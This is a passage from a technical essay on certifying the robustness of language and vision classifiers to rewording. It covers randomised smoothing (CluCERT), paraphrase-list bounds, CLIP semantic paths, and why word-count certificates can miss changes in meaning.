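| Mixed sentiment, convolutional | 0.48, 0.55 | 0.54, 0.46 | 0.45, 0.55 |
| Sarcasm, fully connected | 0.51, 0.71 | 0.43, 0.56 | 0.44, 0.52 |
| Sarcasm, convolutional | 0.48, 0.31 | 0.64, 0.58 | 0.17, 0.16 |

The results are mixed. Fully connected networks fell from 0.47 to 0.28 on the mixed-sentiment templates but hardly changed on the collected sentences. Convolutional networks improved from 0.38 to 0.50 on the negation templates, but that is only about the level of guessing. Some averages mean very little because results varied so widely between networks. For convolutional networks on the sarcasm templates with ε = 0.001, the standard deviation across the 20 networks was 0.40, so some must have got nearly everything right and others nearly everything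 wrong.

The cubes were tiny, with a half-width of 0.01, or 0.3% of the embedding's diameter, which La Malfa and Kwiatkowska give as about 3.17. Such a cube may well contain no word except the one at its centre. The experiment shows that this kind of smoothness does not reliably carry over to negation or sarcasm. It did not test networks trained on real synonym lists, and it used word vectors and very small models, so it provides little evidence about regions around the vectors of a modern sentence encoder.

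Exposure to more language did help. BERT, fine-tuned on the same reviews without any robustness training, had the same ordinary accuracy as the small networks, about 0.90, but scored 0.79 on the negation templates, 0.70 on mixed sentiment and about 0.85 on sarcasm. These scores come from a single model, because fine-tuning took a lot of computation. Adding examples of negation to the training data raised the small recurrent networks' score on the negation templates from 0.48 to 0.64, but had no significant effect on the fully connected or convolutional networks.

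### Votes over randomly altered sentences

Randomised smoothing needs only the classifier's outputs, whereas interval methods need access to the inside of the network. A program makes many random alterations of a text, runs the classifier on each, and returns the majority label. If the majority is large enough, the certificate guarantees that changing a few words of the text will not change this majority label.

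*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to ChatGPT-3.5. A language model first ranks the text's words by importance, and the program keeps only the highest-ranked ones. It then leaves a random s of the n remaining words unchanged and replaces the others with similar words, mostly from the dictionary database WordNet. It makes 1,000 versions this way, embeds them with BERT, keeps only those in the largest cluster, and uses ChatGPT-3.5 to classify them.

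The calculation starts from the chance that a changed word affects a given version. If someone changes d words of the text, a random version keeps at least one of them with probability

$$\Delta_d = 1 - \binom{n-d}{s} \Big/ \binom{n}{s}.$$

Only those versions can receive a different answer, so the share p of votes for the winning class falls by at most $\gamma\Delta_d$, where γ lies between 0 and 1 and describes how often the answer changes in them. With two classes, the vote stands if

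$$p - \gamma\,\Delta_d > 0.5.$$

For a text of ten words with three left unchanged, $\Delta_1$ is 0.3 and $\Delta_2$ is about 0.53. If 95% of the versions vote for the winning class and γ is 1, one change leaves that class with at least 65% of the votes, so it is sure to win. Two changes could leave it with only 42%, so the certified number of changes is one. In practice the program estimates the vote share p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with 95% confidence.

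Across 2,000 texts from each dataset, the average certified number of changed words was:

| Method | Film reviews (SST-2) | News topics (AG News) | Maths problems (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK, which masks words without replacing them | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise, which has a language model fill the gaps | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without clustering | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

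On the film reviews the standard deviation was as large as the average, so the typical review may be well below 1.58.

The certificates are weaker than these figures suggest. Wang and colleagues set γ to roughly p, which is reasonable if the winning class wins as often in versions that keep the changed word as in those that don't. It usually wins more often when an important word is kept. Suppose that each version keeps three of ten words, and that the classifier is right in every version that keeps "robot" and in 64% of the others, or 75% overall. The approximation gives 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.525, which is enough to certify one change. But if somebody misspells "robot" and the classifier fails whenever the misspelling appears, the share of correct votes drops to 45% and the vote flips.

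The proof also requires two texts that differ only in a hidden word to produce the same altered version. This holds if the program fills the gap using only the surrounding words. It can fail if the program uses synonyms of the hidden word, because "good" might become "nice" in one text while "bad" becomes "awful" in the other. And the theorem bounds the vote over all versions, whereas the program computes the certificate from the largest cluster. Wang and colleagues prove that a filter which increases the majority increases the computed number, but they don't prove that the larger number is still valid.

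The first step causes another mismatch. The guarantee counts changes in the shortened text, but one changed word in the original could alter the language model's ranking and so change the shortened text in several places. The guarantee in the table therefore does not apply directly to the full sentence a user types.

### One changed word can reverse the meaning

Even if the proof were flawless, the number of changed words would be a poor measure of change in meaning. Wang and colleagues restrict their random replacements to similar words, but the certificate covers *any* replacement. Changing one word turns "This film is very good" into "This film is not good". If the vote on the first sentence is "positive" and its certificate allows one changed word, the system will provably classify the second sentence as positive too.

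The chatbot filter has the same problem, because "Are you a robot?" and "Are you a doctor?" differ in one word. A certificate for any single-word change would prove that the filter treats a question about medicine as a question about identity. The certificate would not cover "Am I talking to a machine?", which has a different number of words. Both containment problems therefore also occur in a space where every point is a string of words.

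The maths problems are the clearest case. Suppose Ana has 3 pens and buys 4 more. Replacing "4" with "5" changes one word and turns the correct answer from 7 into 8. A certificate for one changed word would guarantee that the system answers 7 to both problems. The average of 1.16 implies that a good number of problems have such a certificate, so either the system provably gives the same answer when a number that matters changes, or the certificates are invalid. Invalid certificates seem more likely. The theorem relies on hiding words at random, but WordNet offers few synonyms for a numeral, so the program may leave most numerals in place in every version.

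The topic of a long news article seldom depends on three or four words, so the figure of 3.51 for news is more clearly a good result than the one for film reviews. For short questions, a larger certified number is good only until it covers word changes that should change the answer.

Restricting the permitted changes to synonyms avoids most of this. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports that its method certifies 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews against word substitutions. It also reports that the random changes in SAFER, an earlier smoothing method, connect many unrelated words, since a chain of synonyms can link two words that are not synonyms themselves. SAFER gained some robustness, but its ordinary accuracy fell from 96% to 82%.

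### A list of sentences

A developer can avoid empty embedding space by listing the sentences and checking each one. Huang and colleagues did this for the last column of their table. For example, "you've seen them a million times" has 2,951 versions with up to three typos, and a program can classify them all. This check needs no verifier, covers the encoder as well as the classifier, and gives an exact answer, but only for the listed sentences.

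*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* turns a list into a somewhat more general statement. For a text x, someone declares a finite set of paraphrases, and a program finds the largest distance R from E(x) to any of their embeddings. Let d be the vector of a document, with length 1. Then for every listed paraphrase x′,

$$|E(x)\cdot d - E(x')\cdot d| \le \|E(x) - E(x')\| \le R.$$

If the system retrieves every document whose similarity to the query exceeds a threshold, and a document's similarity exceeds it by more than R, every listed paraphrase also retrieves that document. The proof assistant Lean checks the argument, except for a few basic facts of geometry that the code assumes. The assumption that the paraphrases are faithful appears by name in the certificate, which is good practice because anyone who relies on the proof can see which part is a human or machine judgement.

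Unlike checking each sentence, this method gives a radius R that does not depend on d, so the program computes it once for all documents, including ones that arrive later. The same inequality holds for any classifier that applies a single linear score with a unit-length weight vector to the embedding. For a fixed classifier and a fixed list, though, running the classifier on every sentence is simpler and more precise.

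The bound tends to be too wide to be useful. A paraphrase with a cosine of 0.9 to the original is at a distance of $\sqrt{0.2}$, or 0.45, so a similarity of 0.84 would be safe only with a threshold below 0.39. In the test on short questions, the set of ten best documents changed for 81% to 85% of the pairs of question and paraphrase. The preprint used 70% of each list to compute R and tested whether the bound could predict changes for the other 30%. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.13, while the target set in advance was 0.65. On longer paragraphs the ten best documents changed less often, but the score was still below 0.15.

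A list of paraphrases can support a claim about unlisted sentences if they come from the same source. If a program writes 25 paraphrases and then a 26th in the same way, the reasoning used earlier for boxes shows that the 26th falls inside the ball of radius R with probability at least 25/26, or about 96%. This bound is far higher than the one for a box in 30 dimensions. However, for most of the short questions, a ball that large also contained a sentence with a different meaning. The 96% also applies only to sentences the program writes, not to those people type.

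For the chatbot, the obvious list to check is every sentence the R-U-A-Robot grammar can generate. An encoder the size of Sentence-BERT could process them quickly. A system that passed on all of them would have a stronger guarantee for those sentences than any experiment with boxes has produced. But the grammar missed more than half of the positive phrasings that crowd workers wrote, and those would have no guarantee. The remaining argument for certifying regions is that a certified box might contain some of these phrasings.

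### Paths along a direction of meaning

The approaches described so far treat rewording as a discrete change, while *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (June 2026) treats a change of meaning as gradual movement in one direction of the embedding space. The paper studies CLIP, which embeds images and captions in the same space and assigns each image to the class whose caption is closest.

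Take a photograph of gyoza, a kind of dumpling, and ask what happens as it becomes more triangular. The method embeds the two captions "a photo of gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza", whose vectors span a plane. It splits the photograph's vector z into a part inside that plane, of length r, and a remainder $z_\perp$ at right angles to it. Then it rotates the first part and leaves the remainder alone:

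$$z(\varphi) = r\,(\cos\varphi\; e_1 + \sin\varphi\; e_2) + z_\perp,$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the plane. The difference between the scores of any two classes along this path has the form

$$A\cos\varphi + B\sin\varphi + C.$$

The answer can change only at angles where such a difference is zero, and a formula gives those angles exactly. For example, if A = 0.3, B = −0.3 and C = 0, the two classes tie at 45 degrees. If the rotation runs from 0 to 60 degrees, the answer is certain to be the first class for the first three quarters of the rotation. For the photograph of gyoza, the answer changed to samosa 77% of the way through the rotation.

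The formula is exact, but its interpretation assumes that the strength of an attribute in a vector is the vector's cosine similarity to the attribute's caption. Strengths then add when vectors do, because the dot product is linear. Experiments would have to test whether rotating in the plane makes a dumpling more triangular *and changes nothing else*. The points along the path also may not be the vectors of any image.

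To test this, the researchers collected sequences of images in which an attribute gradually changes and fitted a reference path through their vectors. They then compared the share of each path on which the original class was still predicted. For generated images of pets changing colour, the average discrepancy was 6.9 percentage points when a caption set the end of the path and 4.1 when an image did. ExactLine, an existing method that draws a straight line between two images, had a discrepancy of 12.6.

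The version that uses only captions was slightly worse than ExactLine for the colour of food in generated images, the style of objects and the background of aircraft. For the viewpoint of aircraft, both new versions were off by about 27 points. Several discrepancies were exactly zero, which the researchers note can happen when the answer never changes along the reference path. The tests on real photographs are also somewhat circular, because the images in each sequence were ordered by their CLIP-style similarity to the caption.

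All the inputs were images. The construction could carry over to sentences that differ in a graded attribute, such as politeness or urgency. The finding that role codes can rebuild most of a sentence's vector gives the additive picture some support. But many changes that matter are not graded. No sentence is 40% of the way from "Are you a robot?" to "Are you not a robot?", and no obvious attribute increases between "Are you a robot?" and "Am I talking to a machine?".

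Certifying the chatbot's classifier along the straight line between two embedded sentences would take a fraction of a second. The input to each of the 128 hidden units changes at a constant rate along the line, so each unit switches on or off at most once. The network is therefore linear on each of at most 129 pieces of the line, and checking the score at the two ends and the switching points proves the result for the whole line. But a line is an even thinner set than a box, and there is no reason to expect a third sentence's embedding to lie on it.

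### Robust in one space, fragile in another

The choice between these certificates matters more because robustness to small movements of a vector does not reliably imply robustness to changes of meaning. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of robustness in two image classifiers, an ordinary network and a concept bottleneck model. A concept bottleneck model first predicts attributes that people can name, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then derives the class from them.

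An image generator changed pictures in two ways. Geometric changes add a small amount of noise to the vector from which the generator draws the image, while semantic changes reverse a few named attributes before it draws. When an attack program searched for harmful changes to pictures of birds, the concept model was more robust than the ordinary network to geometric attacks but less robust to semantic ones.

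Other tests ranked the models differently. When the birds were changed at random, the concept model changed its answer more often than the ordinary network for both kinds of change, though only the difference with five reversed attributes remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Smoothing certificates generally gave the ordinary network a larger certified distance under geometric noise and a similar or slightly larger certified number of reversed attributes. On an easier dataset, both models were almost perfectly stable, so the comparison did not distinguish them.

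The study used generated images, not text, so it cannot show how large the divergence is for sentences. It does show that one model can have higher geometric robustness than another but be less robust to semantic changes. Its semantic measure counts an unchanged answer as robust, even though the correct answer may have changed. For example, a bird with five of the generator's 15 attributes reversed may well belong to another species.
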